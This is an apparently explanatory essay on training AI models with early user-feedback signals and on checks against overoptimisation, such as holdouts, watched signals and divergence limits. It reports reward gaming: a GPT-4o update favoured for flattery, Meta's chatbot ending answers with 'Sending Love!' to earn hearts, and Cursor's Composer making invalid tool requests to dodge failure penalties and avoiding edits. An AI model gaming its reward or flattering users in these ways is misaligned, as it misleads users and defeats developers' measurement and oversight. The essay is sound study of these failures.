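*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, before launching a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of the version that OpenAI launched and were more likely to return to it daily. Actual return visits therefore favoured the same version as the ratings and did not reveal its flattery.

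Choosing from a handful of versions applies little optimisation pressure, but training had already applied much more by pushing the model towards answers that users liked. Those answers also brought people back. A second surrogate gives little protection if the same shortcut raises both.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often. Either way, heavy use was a poor indicator of well-being. Return visits remained a business goal after OpenAI withdrew the update. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT shared a memo with staff that included the aim of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

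### Training on the reactions of live users

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a training signal partly because they were associated with retention. New users whose share of hearted messages was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for other differences such as how many messages they sent that day.

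The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then tested it on 10 versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts. Few surrogates pass such a demanding test, but the model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

They then used it as a reward, together with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a small weight on hearts, users gave the model 9.7 percent more hearts than they gave a version trained without this reward. With three times that weight, the increase was 28 percent. Helpfulness and safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell further at the larger one. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began to end its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

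People often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, so an affectionate goodbye is an easy way to get one. The reward model correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but receiving a heart was less closely linked to helping the user, and the correlation of 0.95 didn't measure that link. The drops in helpfulness and safety come from other reward models' scores, so they suggest a trade-off but aren't direct evidence of harm.

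Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, uses a signal closer to the outcome. It trains its model Composer partly on whether users keep the code it writes, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

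Composer still learned to exploit the reward in two ways. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid requests as failures. The model also began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

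Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks succeed less easily in live use than in simulations, because real users are trying to get something done. This helps when users notice the problem quickly. But most of Cursor's feedback arrives within an hour, too early to show that code that works today can be difficult to maintain next year. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent and clearer as models take on longer tasks, since users will judge a complete result. If users judge that result as soon as they receive it, the signal will still be immediate approval.

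### Checks before the outcome arrives

The easiest check is to compare a change's effects on the early signals with those in past experiments. If no past change added more than half a visit per user and a new one adds three, the index is extrapolating. The data are already available, so the main drawback is false alarms. Teams usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so an excellent change can look as unusual as a harmful one.

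This check misses familiar effects with unfamiliar causes, so nagging that adds only 0.3 visits per user would pass. Looking at signals together helps, because a rise in visits along with a fall in reading time may be unusual even if each change alone is not.

Developers can also keep some early signals out of the reward and watch them during training. For the app, these might include muted notifications or complaints. Cursor used Composer's editing rate this way. Signals kept out of the reward can't help train the policy, and someone has to guess in advance which signals a shortcut would affect.

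The check fails if the shortcut improves the watched signals too, as flattery did with return visits. It also becomes less reliable with use, because a team that changes the reward every time a watched signal drops, or keeps only the training runs in which that signal looks good, is optimising the signal as well.

A surrogate that works on average can still fail within particular groups. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 30 A/B tests with data from a video service. The best early signals had the same sign as the overall long-run effect in 97 percent of the tests. Within groups of users divided by how active they were, the early effect had the opposite sign to that overall long-run effect 68 percent of the time. Some of these mismatches may be noise. *PROXIMA* also did not compare the early effect with each group's own long-run effect, so in other cases the early signal may have been right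 about a group that responded differently from everyone else. The result is a reason to examine groups separately, but it doesn't show how often a surrogate misleads.

### Checks against the long-run outcome

Once outcomes arrive, an analyst can test whether the treatment still predicts them after adjusting for the surrogates. In the budget example, the three visits prompted by nagging predict a gain of 1.8 units, but the true effect is −0.3, so the surrogates leave an effect of −2.1 unexplained. The test requires waiting the full time for the outcome and having enough participants to detect the remaining effect.

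By then, the experiment has measured the true effect of that treatment, so the test is mainly useful for deciding whether to trust the surrogates for similar treatments in future. If visits pass the test for better content, they may still fail it for nagging. Effects through routes that the surrogates miss can also cancel out. A policy might harm users through one route and help them through another, with no average effect until further training strengthens the harmful route.

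The most direct check is a long-run holdout that keeps some users on the old policy. It works even if the surrogate is invalid, and it includes the effects of shortcuts nobody anticipated. It also has the largest drawbacks, because the holdout group misses real improvements and a harmful policy may reach most users before the result is known.

If the policy keeps changing, the holdout measures the combined effect of all its versions, about 1,750 a year at one release every five hours. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a system that learns from its users keeps changing even when nobody is working on it. A developer could isolate the effect of one version by keeping another random group on a frozen copy of the new policy, but that version would be a year old.

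A holdout also measures only the outcome the developer chose. If that outcome is daily use, an assistant that flatters users may look successful for as long as the flattery keeps them using it.

### Refitting the surrogate and limiting the policy

A developer can refit the surrogate after each policy change, using results from the new policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using small language models and a larger reward model in place of human judges. In each round, they collected the larger model's judgements of the latest policy's answers, retrained the surrogate reward model and trained a policy on it.

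Overoptimisation usually shrank with each round, but some remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains were small after the third. Keeping all the earlier judgements worked much better than using only the latest ones. Starting each round from the original model was most reliable, although it limited how much the policy could build on earlier training. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from overoptimisation, so correcting the reward may not be enough to remove behaviour learned under the old one.

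In these experiments, the judgements arrived immediately. If the outcome takes a year to arrive, four rounds take four years, and each new policy serves users for a year before its results can correct the surrogate. A developer can shorten the wait by refitting to intermediate outcomes, but those are surrogates too. Refitting also can't add a signal that nobody recorded. In the budget example, an index based only on visits still scored nagging higher when half of the visits in its data came from nagging.

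The last safeguard is a limit on how far the policy may move from the original. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A tighter limit gives up gains that the data could support, while a looser one risks overoptimisation. Developers often apply the limit as a penalty on divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at the same divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

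A limit also blocks improvements that require large changes in behaviour, and it can still let through small harmful changes. Gao and colleagues note that a well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small divergence. Meta used a divergence penalty, and its model still learned to send love. In the budget example, reducing the budget from 3 to 1 cuts the harm from 0.3 units to 0.1, but optimising the index still favours nagging over better content, which would have added 0.2.
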